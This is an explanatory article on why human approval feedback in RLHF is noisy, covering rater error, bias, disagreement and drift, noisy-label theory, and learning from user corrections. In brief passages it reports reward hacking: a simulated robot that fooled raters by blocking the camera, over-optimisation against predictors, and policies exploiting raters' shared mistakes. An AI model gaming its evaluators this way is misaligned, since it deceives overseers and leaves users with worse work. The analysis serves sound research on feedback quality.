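# How people and machines can reduce noise in approval feedback by learning from each other

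## What is the feedback loop, and what makes approval a noisy signal?

Many AI systems, including chatbots, learn how to behave from people's approval. Developers show people the system's outputs, record their judgments, and train a second model to predict those judgments. They then adjust the system until the second model rates its outputs highly. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because nobody knows how to write "a helpful answer" as a formula, but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one.

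People's approval doesn't reliably show what they value. They word requests loosely, click the wrong button, fall for the same tricks as other people, want different things and change their minds. A model trained on their verdicts learns all of this along with what they value. One remedy is a feedback loop in which both people and the model learn. People restate what they wanted after seeing what they got, more people judge the results, and developers retrain the model on the new judgements.

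### Once round the loop

Suppose a manager gives a four-page sales report to an office assistant, a program that edits documents, and types the command "Shorten this report". The policy, the part of the program that chooses how to respond, produces a two-page version with all the sales figures gone. The manager is the first rater, a person who judges whether a result deserves approval, and she rejects it. She then improves the command by asking the assistant to keep the figures and fit the report on one page, and the assistant tries again.

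Users constantly correct chatbots' responses, often with some irritation. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a YES or NO on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and replies "I said YES or NO only."

In the full loop, the developer also sends both attempts to several other raters, who see the command and the result and give their own verdicts. All the verdicts become training data for the approval predictor, a model that estimates whether people will approve of a given result for a given command. (Engineers call it a reward model when its estimates are used to train a policy.) The developer completes the round by retraining the predictor, training the policy against it and releasing the new version. The next manager who types "Shorten this report" then gets a different first attempt.

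### From verdicts to a predictor, and from a predictor to a policy

Raters can judge a single result, with a yes or no or a score from one to five, or they can compare two results and pick the better one. With yes-or-no data the predictor simply learns to output a probability of approval. For comparisons, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns pairwise choices into scores. The predictor gives each result a score s, and the chance that a rater prefers result B to result A is

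P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_B − s_A))

If two versions have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. Suppose the version without figures scores 0.2 and the one-page version with figures scores 1.2. The gap of 1 gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers the second. If she does, the training procedure records a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of 0.73, or about 0.31. If she picks the other version, the penalty is 1.31. Training adjusts the predictor over thousands of comparisons to make the total penalty as small as possible. The quality of the shortened report affects the calculation only through the raters' choices.

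The policy can then train for a while without people. It writes several shortened reports, the predictor scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (a method of learning by trial and error) changes the policy to make high-scoring versions more likely. A small amount of human judgement can therefore guide a lot of training, but the predictor's mistakes affect all of that training too. If the policy is optimised too far against the predictor, predicted approval rises while real approval falls, which is called over-optimisation.

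The modern version of the method dates from 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and Atari game players without showing them the score. A contractor read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds each, and said which was better. A reward predictor was repeatedly refitted to all the comparisons so far. At the same time, the policy acted and learned from the predicted reward, and the software sent the human new pairs of clips from its recent behaviour. Teaching a simulated robot to do backflips took about 900 comparisons, less than an hour of someone's time.

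The team already treated human judgement as noisy. Their formula assumed a 10% chance that the human had answered at random, so no prediction could go above 95% or below 5%. If two clips differ by 6 points of score, a single wrong click adds a penalty of about 6 under the plain formula but about 3 with this allowance, so one mistake does less to pull the two scores together. The team also compared people with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. On most of the Atari games, training on people's comparisons worked about as well as training on the program's or slightly worse, and often only as well as training on 40% fewer of the program's comparisons. This gives a rough measure of the effect of human noise on tasks where a two-second clip shows most of what matters.

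Continual updating was important. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, which produced extremely long rallies. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* explains that the policy kept exploring and reached situations on which nobody had given feedback, and the predictor overestimated the rewards for some of them.

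### Five sources of noise

Misleading verdicts can enter the data for several reasons, and fixing one may not help with another. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) makes this point based on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten people who have worked on labelling teams. It describes managers who blamed widespread disagreement on carelessness and refused to pay large numbers of raters, when the more likely cause was unclear instructions or material that nobody could have labelled.

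| Source of noise | In the office example | Reissuing the command | Adding raters | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous command | "Shorten" leaves open whether the figures may go | Reduces it | Exposes it | Carries the answer over to later commands |
| A rater's slip | A tired rater approves a version she would normally reject | Little effect | Reduces it | Reduces it, given many similar cases |
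| Shared bias | Every rater likes the tidy page and misses a miscopied number | No effect | No effect if newcomers share the bias | Teaches it to the predictor |
| Real disagreement | Finance wants the figures, marketing wants the story | Settles it for one person | Measures it | Helps only if the predictor keeps the split |
| Shifting standards | A year on, one clean page no longer impresses anyone | States the current wish | No effect | Follows the shift, with a delay |

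Reissuing a command helps most when the original was ambiguous. Raters who see only "Shorten this report" and the version without figures may well approve that version, and reasonably so, since the command allows it. Even a hundred raters could not establish what the manager meant, and she may not have known herself. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes developers who kept revising their criteria as they graded a model's outputs, because reading the outputs showed them what they cared about. Her second command can therefore express a wish she had not clearly formed when she typed the first.

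Slips are the friendliest kind of noise. They are random errors: they fall either way, so they cancel out over many ratings. It is surprisingly hard to say how common they are, because the natural check is to ask the same person the same question twice, and researchers rarely do that. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers in which just 56 reported such a test. One that did so elsewhere gave a sobering answer. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), the project's own reference labeller went back to 232 images after three months, grading again how far cloud hid the view, and changed 54% of the exact labels. But of the 161 images that received a visibility grade both times, 89% kept their broad grouping as good or poor. Judgements near a boundary wobble a lot, and a coarse approve-or-reject verdict is probably much steadier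 than a fine grade. (Some of those changes may also reflect a shift in the labeller's standard over the summer. Two readings can't separate the two.)

None of the three steps reliably removes a shared bias, or systematic error. When many raters make mistakes in the same direction, more ratings only make the wrong answer look more certain. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the people judging the clips. More viewers at the same camera angle would have made the same mistake. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick lines in the scene so that raters could judge depth. For text, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists preferences for longer answers and for fluent but wrong ones among the common errors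 in preference data. In the office example, an accountant with the original report open would catch the miscopied number, but adding raters who lack that knowledge and the report would help little.

Real disagreement and rater error look the same in the data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) took two collections of chatbot answers in which several people had judged every pair, and found that raters diverged on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. They read samples of these cases to assign causes, and cited length in 38% and 44% of them and an underspecified request in 20% and 22%. They concluded that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than rater error. This is plausible, though researchers looking for a reason behind a careless rating can often find one. It is harder to dispute their finding that preference predictors trained in the standard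 way scored one answer above the other about as decisively when raters had split as when they had agreed. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that disagreement on subjective tasks carries information but is mixed with the effects of inattention and vague instructions, which researchers have to remove first.

Raters' standards also change over time. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) traces how its visitors judged unchanged models more and more harshly from 2023 to 2024. The same individuals became stricter, so a change in who visited can't fully explain the trend. The shift appeared in absolute judgements, such as whether an answer is good enough, but not in judgements of which answer is better. Comparing results with those of an unchanged reference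 model measured in the same period removed the shift. This is a good reason to prefer comparisons to ratings, but old comparisons can also become outdated. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes drift in how much weight people give to different qualities of an answer, which can reverse their preference between two answers. Retraining on fresh verdicts keeps the predictor current in either case, but it doesn't show whether the assistant got worse or the raters got stricter.

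### Three things "more accurate" can mean

If a developer reports that the approval predictor has become more accurate after five rounds, this most likely means that it matches ratings better. The developer can easily check this by holding back some comparisons from training and counting how often the predictor picks the same winner as the rater. A predictor that favors tidy pages as much as the raters do will score very well on this test.

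A more demanding standard is what the same people would say on reflection, with enough time and the original report in front of them. Hardly anyone measures this. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some ratings express no preference, because people will give a number when asked for one. When they removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random inconsistency would mostly have cancelled out in the averages. But the remaining raters may differ from those removed in values as well as consistency, so the result does not show that the new verdicts are what people would say on reflection.

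Another question is how well the machine does the task, meaning whether the one-page report has the right figures and serves its reader. This depends on the policy, and a better predictor does not guarantee it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several experiments in which more accurate predictors failed to produce stronger language models after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a predictor's accuracy on a test set and the quality of the policy it trains.

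Anthropic and Meta have both seen this gap in practice. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic retrained its predictors on fresh comparisons. Its models improved, but crowdworkers' scores for them did not match the predictors' forecasts. *CharacterFlywheel*, by Nie, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026), describes a version of a social chatbot whose answers scored higher with the predictor than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user conversations. In a live trial, its measured usage fell by 2.9%. Usage is also a poor proxy for considered approval, so the trial compared one proxy with another.

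### Has anyone tested the three steps together?

An experiment could turn reissuing, extra raters and retraining on or off independently and measure task success in all eight combinations. No published study appears to have done this.

The closest example is probably DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People gave spoken-style instructions to an agent in a simulated playroom, and raters later watched the recordings and marked moments of progress or failure. The team used these marks to train a predictor, then used the predictor to train the agent. For one task, building towers, they ran this cycle twice, with 55,000 recorded sessions in the first round and 66,000 in the second. Each round produced a better agent, and the second agent scored above human players on the team's tower test. So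 the whole cycle can work, at least on a narrow task. But most sessions had a single rater (the average across the full dataset was 1.2), and the team did not vary the number. People also could not respond to the agent while it trained, for example by rephrasing a request when it picked up the wrong block, because the software replayed their recorded instructions whatever the agent did.

Other projects cover different parts. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2022), users instructed an agent and gave live feedback over 11 rounds, knowing that their instructions and feedback would train its successors. That is long for this field, but the feedback came from the person giving the instructions, not from a growing panel. Meta's team built 15 versions of its chatbot and, in a side experiment, compared training on one rater's verdict with training on the unanimous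 verdict of three. The team did not test what users' reworded requests contributed.

Research on people and machines adapting to each other goes by names such as "co-learning" and "co-adaptation", which *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) criticizes researchers for using interchangeably. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works and found only seven in which both sides adapted and only eleven that followed anyone beyond a single episode. It concludes that "almost nothing scores the loop". For now, the case for running all three steps together has to rely on experiments that mostly tested them one at a time.

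## Can a predictor be more accurate than the people who trained it?

A predictor can be more accurate than the people who trained it if their mistakes are random. Suppose the office assistant shortens hundreds of different reports and drops the sales figures from all of them, so the right verdict is always "reject". Each rater judges one report, and 30% of the raters approve theirs by mistake, for reasons unrelated to the report. About 70% of the verdicts are then rejections. A predictor that learns to treat these reports as one kind of case will predict the more common verdict, "reject", every time. It will be right about all of them, even though about 30% of its training labels were wrong.

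Pooling works better with more cases. With a single report, the predictor has a 70% chance of learning the right verdict. With five, the majority verdict is right 84% of the time, and with 25 it is right 98% of the time. The same arithmetic applies when several raters vote on one result, but here each report is judged only once, so the predictor has to learn what different reports have in common to pool their verdicts.

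A model trained on too few examples may memorise the mistakes in their labels. In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) give an example with eight possible inputs, where a quarter of the labels are flipped at random. A learner that sees eight labelled examples can fit all eight, including the wrong ones, and ends up right on 75% of inputs. A learner that sees 32 examples meets the same input several times with conflicting labels, so it can no longer fit the wrong ones as well. The best it can do is fit 75% of the labels, and the rule that does so is right on all eight inputs.

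### The theorem and its conditions

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a general version of this for yes-or-no labels. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, a learner that sees only the noisy labels can approach the best possible accuracy on the true ones. The proof assumes that labels are flipped at random, independently of one another. The flip rate may differ between results that deserve approval and results that don't, but nothing else about the result may affect it. The two rates must add to less than 1, so if they are equal, each must be below one half. The proof also assumes that the learner knows the rates, although in their experiments the researchers tuned them on noisy data.

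Their method changes the penalty for a wrong prediction. With an equal flip rate e on both sides, it becomes

corrected penalty = [(1 − e) × penalty for the label given − e × penalty for the opposite label] / (1 − 2e)

The predictor that gave the one-page report with figures a 73% chance of winning had a penalty of 0.31 if the rater chose that version and 1.31 if she chose the other. If e is 0.3, the corrected penalties are −0.44 and 2.06. If the version with figures really is better, raters choose it 70% of the time, and the average corrected penalty is 0.7 × (−0.44) + 0.3 × 2.06 = 0.31, the same as for a rater who never slipped. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same correction for training a policy directly on people's comparisons, and puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%. The formula divides by zero at an error rate of 50%, where raters' choices are random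 and contain no information about which version is better.

Noisier labels still mean that more of them are needed, and the number rises steeply as the error rate e approaches 50%. The main error term in the theorem grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e) and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. The same guarantee therefore takes about six times as many labels at a 30% error rate as it would with no errors, and 25 times as many at 40%. In the experiments, flipping 40% of the labels on an artificial problem with two input variables lowered accuracy only from 90.8% to 88.5%. On a heart-disease dataset with 270 cases, one of the team's methods scored 83% with 20% of the labels flipped and 57% with 40% flipped.

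Unequal error rates need a further adjustment. Suppose raters mistakenly approve 40% of bad results but reject only 10% of good ones. A predictor trained in the ordinary way would approve any kind of result with more than a 20% chance of being good, because the mistaken approvals raise that kind's approval rate above 50%. Natarajan and colleagues correct for this by giving approvals and rejections different weights in training.

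Preference data probably break the condition that nothing else about the result affects the error rate. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more errors than simple ones. If the error rate stays below half for every kind of case, the more common label is still right for each kind, and the hard cases just need more data. But if most raters get some kind of case wrong, the more common label is wrong for those cases.

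### Why a good predictor can get a low score

When the test labels contain mistakes too, a predictor loses marks for being right. Let a be its true accuracy and e the raters' error rate. Its answer matches a test label when both are right or, since there are only two possible answers, when both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If raters are wrong 30% of the time (e = 0.3), a perfect predictor scores 70% against their labels. A predictor that is right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%. One that is right 70% of the time, as often as a rater, scores 58%, which is also how often two raters would agree. A score of 66% could therefore come from a mediocre predictor with careful raters or an excellent one with careless raters.

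A developer who knows e can calculate a as (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e). *TripScore* (2025), a benchmark for AI travel planning, uses a version of this formula for three possible answers. Its raters agreed with each other 71.7% of the time, from which the team inferred that each gave the right answer about 84% of the time. The team then estimated that a model that matched the raters 60.3% of the time was right 68.9% of the time. To check the calculation, they predicted that all three raters would agree 59.4% of the time, and the observed figure was 59.0%. This supports the assumption that the raters erred independently, but "right" here can only mean the answer that raters tend to give. If they all tended towards the same wrong answer, the calculation would count that answer as right.

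Noisy tests also shrink the differences between predictors. At e = 0.3, a ten-point difference in true accuracy becomes a four-point difference in test scores. The better predictor still scores higher on average, as long as e is the same for every case. If raters make more mistakes on good results than on bad ones, or the reverse, a worse predictor can score higher than a better one. But Chen and colleagues prove that a perfect predictor still gets the highest score if the errors depend only on the true class and the right label is still the most common one. Developers also need a large test. The team calculates that, at 99% confidence, a predictor's long-run accuracy on noisy labels could be up to 4.8 points below its score on a test of 1,000 labels, which is equivalent to 12 points of true accuracy at a 30% error rate.

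A score can also be suspiciously high. For *TASTE* (2026), five designers voted on pairs of AI-made graphics. A predictor that got every clear majority right and guessed on the 3–2 splits would score 76.7%. The team is therefore suspicious of any score above 78%, which most likely means that test data have leaked into training or that the "true" labels measure something else.

The formula changes when the two kinds of mistake differ in frequency and the aim is to measure how many results are good. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a language model that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. If half the answers are right, it will pass 60% of them; if none are, it will still pass 30%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard correction:

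true share = (share passed + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge fails, and q₁ is the share of right answers that it passes. In the example, (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) gives back 50%. If developers have a smaller set of answers with trusted labels, they can use it to estimate q₀ and q₁.

### Are raters' mistakes random enough?

Image classifiers can be more accurate than the labels they were trained on. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labelled examples to the training data for every correctly labelled handwritten digit. Only about 11 in every 101 labels were right, against 10 for pure guessing, yet the best network read over 90% of the test digits correctly. Noisier labels meant that more data was needed. Reaching 90% took 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random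 labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, later proved that some networks, given unlimited data, can tolerate evenly spread errors up to the theoretical limit, which is 90% wrong labels for ten digits and 50% for approve or reject.

The gap between those limits makes the digit results less reassuring than they look. The wrong labels for a digit are spread over nine alternatives, so the right label can be the most common even when most labels are wrong. An approve-or-reject question has only one wrong answer, so that answer becomes the most common label whenever most raters are wrong. Rolnick and colleagues also tried skewing the errors towards digits that networks easily confuse, and the networks still performed well as long as the right label stayed slightly more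 common than any wrong one. But the errors in these experiments depended at most on the true digit, not on how a particular image looked.

However, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that raters' errors are systematic. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, describes them as "regular, compactly describable, predictable". If so, the best predictor of the raters' scores must also predict their mistakes, including the high ones they give to results that fool them.

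Suppose raters always choose the longer of two answers, and the longer one is better in 60 of every 100 pairs. Then 40% of their labels are wrong. Random error could produce the same rate, but here the raters are wrong on every pair where the shorter answer is better. A predictor trained on these labels learns to pick the longer answer. On new pairs, it matches the raters 100% of the time and is right 60% of the time, however much data it gets.

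If the bias is weaker, more data can make the predictor worse. Suppose raters choose the longer answer 70% of the time when the shorter one is better. The arithmetic that helped with random errors now works in reverse:

| Similar pairs pooled | Chance that the majority is right, with 30% random errors | Chance that the majority is right, when 70% share an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% |
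| 25 | 98% | 2% |

Real raters seem to lean this way, though less strongly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research showing that longer answers are over-represented among the winners in preference data, and that training greatly amplifies a slight skew. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that tired or unmotivated raters may fall back on "longer is better". If so, some careless errors aren't random, and pooling ratings won't remove them. The predictor can't easily identify these errors either because, as *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out, raters' choices don't come with their reasons.

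Removing the bias towards longer answers is difficult because people sometimes have good reason to want them. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two corrections for length that lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled failures on prompts where people favoured the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested predictors on school maths problems and found that, with correctness held fixed, an older one rewarded wordiness and some newer ones penalised it.

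Predictors don't always copy raters' errors exactly, either. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people with four reward models trained on a popular preference dataset. The models favored agreeable answers about as much as people did, but the two groups differed quite a lot in how much they favored jargon and vagueness. Some of a predictor's biases therefore come from training rather than from the raters, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't cover those biases.

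Even a few patterned errors can lower a model's accuracy more than the same number of random ones. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) estimated the effect on a text classifier trained on labels from a language model. Random errors in 3.5% of labels would lower its accuracy by 0.1 points, whereas the same share of errors that always swapped a given label for the same similar one would lower it by 1.3 points. Both losses are small, which suggests that rare patterned errors don't greatly reduce average accuracy.

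In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue with John Wentworth, Eli Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. Wentworth replies that errors are fine if they are slight everywhere, but that human ratings are wildly wrong about some kinds of outcome. Tyre suggests that a huge and varied set of examples might still specify what people value accurately enough. Wentworth accepts that an AI could learn the concept that way, but expects training on ratings to aim it at the rating process instead. Neither had an experiment to settle the disagreement.

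A predictor can be more accurate than the people who trained it and still repeat the errors most of them share. Suppose raters make random errors 30% of the time on nine tenths of cases, and 70% of them make the same error on the remaining tenth. The raters are right 66% of the time. A predictor that pools enough of their ratings is right 90% of the time, but wrong on all of the last tenth. It agrees with 70% of held-out ratings, the same score a perfect predictor would get if raters made random errors 30% of the time on every case, so this test can't reveal the shared error. The predictor works well for sorting ordinary results, but using it to train a policy is riskier, because the policy can learn to produce more results like those in the last tenth.

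### How often raters and predictors agree

Agreement rates are the most common evidence of how noisy preference data are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. *TaP* (2025) measured agreement between different people on general chatbot answers, and *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) did the same for the persuasiveness of arguments. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models, one public and one proprietary, on pairs where a person had picked a clear winner. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six people and a language model decide whether answers showed a specific fault described in a written rubric.

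| Who agrees with whom | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A person with themselves after three days | 68.0% | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* |
| Two people, general answers | nearly 80% | *TaP* |
| Two people, travel plans (three options) | 71.7% | *TripScore* |
| Two people, persuasiveness | 56.0% | *STATe-of-Thoughts* |
| One designer with the panel's majority | 74.1% | *TASTE* |
| Public reward model with a person | 57–71%, depending on subject | *DualEval* |
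| Proprietary reward model with a person | 72–88%, depending on subject | *DualEval* |
| Language model with a person, general answers | up to 90.3% | *TaP* |
| Language model with a person, written rubric | 86.7% | *EUDAIMONIA* |

The repeat test is especially useful because differences in taste between people can't affect it. If chance alone flips a person's answers, with probability e, two attempts agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 68% therefore implies that e is about 20%, well inside the range where pooling works. People were less consistent on close calls, repeating 73.9% of their strong preferences but only 58.6% of their slight ones. Similarly, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models' scores tracked human ratings less well when two answers were close in quality or people disagreed about them. But the repeat test covered only 75 comparisons, and it can't detect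 a consistent bias, such as always preferring the longer answer.

A reward model's estimated accuracy depends on the error rate assumed for the people it is compared with. On general questions in *DualEval*, the public model matched people 59.6% of the time. If the people were wrong 30% of the time, at random, the model's true accuracy would be 74%, slightly better than their 70%. But under that assumption, even a model that was always right would match them only 70% of the time, and the proprietary model matched them 74.2% of the time on the same questions. Either those people made fewer mistakes or the proprietary model had learned to repeat some of them.

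*STATe-of-Thoughts* comes closer to comparing a model with an individual rater. The researchers left out one person at a time and checked whether that person or the language model agreed better with the others. The model did at least as well as the person left out in 84.1% of comparisons. It can evidently stand in for an average rater on this task, though people agreed only 56% of the time, so matching one is a low standard.

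Some high agreement figures partly reflect how a team selected its data. Many teams report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after several changes, including collecting up to five ratings per answer and keeping the three that agreed most. Dropping outliers raises agreement whether or not they were wrong. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the successor to *HelpSteer2*, reports a kappa of 0.89 over 40,476 comparisons.

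There is no firm figure for how many preference labels are wrong. Pan and colleagues ran an error-detection tool on five public datasets, and it flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the labels, depending on the dataset, including 39% in Anthropic's widely used helpfulness and harmlessness data. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) checked the same Anthropic data against eight reward models and found that about 26% of the labels matched the preferences of three models or fewer. The study also had three people judge a sample again. Plain mislabelling explained 64% of the cases where all eight models and most of these people rejected the original label, but 2% of the cases where the three people disagreed with one another. Most of the other disagreements among the three people came from subjective questions or different standards for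 a good answer.

Using models to check labels has its own weakness, because they can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for people. They may make fewer random mistakes, or they may have learned the same biases from similar data, and either would produce high agreement.

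## What does a machine learn when a command is repeated or reworded?

When people repeat or reword a command, they show that the last attempt failed, and they often say more clearly what they wanted. The manager does both when she tells the office assistant to keep the figures. If she had just typed "no", the developer would know that the first version was bad but not why.

Researchers call a repeated or reworded command implicit feedback, because people give it while trying to get something done, without being asked for a rating. It takes little effort to collect, and it comes from the person who gave the command and knows what it meant. But before a developer can train on a follow-up message, a person or a model usually has to label it as a complaint, a new request or a change of mind.

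### Complaints, corrections and thanks

Much of the research sorts follow-ups into five categories from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend's *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024). The team read 223 conversations between people and chatbots and found 101 pieces of feedback across about a third of them.

| Category | Example | Cases | What it tells the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
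| Repeat or rephrase | The user asks the same question in other words | 37 | The attempt probably failed; new wording may show what was missing |
| Correction | "No, I wanted..." | 18 | The attempt failed, and how to fix it |
| Complaint without correction | "That's incorrect" | 13 | The attempt failed |
| Request for clarification | "Was it like that?" | 24 | The answer was on the right lines but left something out |
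| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 | The attempt probably succeeded |

When someone rephrases a command, developers can compare two attempts at nearly the same task, but they can't safely assume that the second is better. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used a reward model to compare chatbots' answers before and after a complaint. The later answer won 58% of the time in one collection of conversations and 74% in another. By that measure, a developer who always labelled the second attempt as better would mislabel between 26% and 42% of the pairs.

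Users rarely praise a model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to search a public collection of a million conversations, and it extracted about 174,000 pieces of feedback, with roughly 15 negative ones for every positive one. Users have more reason to correct a model than to thank it, because only a correction can get them a better answer.

Praise is also hard to trust. In one of the collections that Liu and colleagues studied, many compliments came from users who wanted to encourage the chatbot to do harmful tasks. If a developer rewards every praised answer, that will include the ones these users praised. People also thank a machine for trying, so the feedback reader in *Learning through Discernment* (2026) does not treat thanks for effort as a clear verdict.

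Finding the feedback also introduces errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to find feedback in conversations they had also labeled themselves, and only 58 of the 134 passages it flagged matched their labels. Many of the others were debatable. One user said they were interested in how the chatbot worked, got a general description, and asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model labeled this as a sign that the first answer had left something out, but the researchers saw a new question. But the model never labeled praise as a complaint, or the reverse. In a harder test by Liu and colleagues, a small OpenAI model had to label every user message in a conversation. It found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of what it flagged was feedback. Both tests used models from 2023 or 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

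### A model that learned from its own conversations

Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, tested whether a model could improve from such reactions alone. They built a game in which a person and a model see the same ten abstract shapes in different orders. The person knows which three to five shapes are the targets and describes them to the model, which selects or deselects shapes after each message. The pair wins if the model has selected exactly the targets within 20 turns. A shape that looks like a bat to one person may look like a lowercase w to another, so players often had to correct the model and try a new description.

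The model had 8 billion parameters, which is small, and the researchers gave it a start by training it on 25 games between people. They then ran the experiment in rounds:

1. Each version of the model played about 330 games with crowdworkers.
2. The researchers took the original model, without any training on the game, and had it read the record of each turn. It had to say whether the player's next message was positive or negative. The prompt explained that words like "no" and "undo" usually signal a mistake, while "good", or simply moving on to the next step, signals approval. It revealed neither the targets nor who won.
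3. In the most successful version, the researchers kept only the turns marked positive and trained the model to imitate what it had done in them, using the data from all rounds so far.
4. They released the retrained model for the next round.

The feedback reader served as an approval predictor, though the team never trained it on anyone's ratings. This can work because reactions are much easier to understand than the task. A reader can recognize "not again" as negative feedback without knowing which shape looks like a bat.

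Over four weeks the team collected 7,230 games containing 55,004 messages. The best version won 31% of its games at the start and 82% after six rounds, and the average game shortened from 8.9 turns to 6.7. Progress stalled in the fourth and fifth rounds before picking up again. Pairs of people won every game. The final model did exactly what a human listener would have done on only 53% of turns, which suggests that corrections helped it win many of its games.

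Almost all of the improvement in the success rate came from the model, rather than from players learning to describe shapes in ways that suited it. When the researchers paired the original model with current players during the last round, it won 33% of its games, compared with 31% at the beginning.

The feedback reader's precision stayed above 90% throughout, so few of the turns it marked positive came from displeased players. The figure is slightly generous because the researchers counted a positive mark as correct if the player was either pleased or neutral. The reader also missed a lot of approval, and its overall accuracy was only somewhat above 60%. But a cautious reader's errors are mostly missed approvals, which do less harm than false ones if developers train only on turns marked positive. A missed approval leaves out one training example, while a false approval teaches the model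 a mistake.

Versions that learned only from positive turns did better than those that also used negative ones. Chen and colleagues explain this by the number of possible actions. Ten shapes allow 1,024 different selections, so learning that one was wrong leaves 1,023 possibilities, whereas an approved selection gives the model something to copy. This explanation makes sense, but some of the difference may come from the training algorithms. The positive-only versions learned by plain imitation, while the others used two other algorithms, one of which became unstable and began to produce invalid moves. Negative feedback did help chatbots in *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which paired answers that users disliked with fresh ones from the model.

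The game also favours this kind of learning because a player who ignores a wrong selection will lose, so moving on is good evidence of approval. Someone chatting with an office assistant can move on because the answer was good, because it was good enough, or because they gave up and did the work themselves. The researchers also warn that their model specialised in the game and probably lost some of its other abilities.

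### Which words was the user complaining about?

Chen and colleagues reduced every follow-up to a label such as positive or negative, which discards the person's clearer statement of what they wanted. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method that keeps this statement. Chatbots can often fix an answer once they have seen the complaint, and the method uses this ability to work out which parts of the original answer caused the problem.

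They take the conversation up to the answer, the answer itself and the user's next message. The model first calculates how likely it was to write each word of its answer, given only the conversation. It then calculates the same thing again with the user's next message added to the prompt, along with a note that this message comes from the future and should guide the answer. Each word gets a credit:

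credit = ln(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

Training makes words with positive credit more likely and words with negative credit less likely. The model is in effect learning from a copy of itself that is given the user's reaction, so researchers call the method self-distillation. It needs no ratings, no reward model and no new answer from the model.

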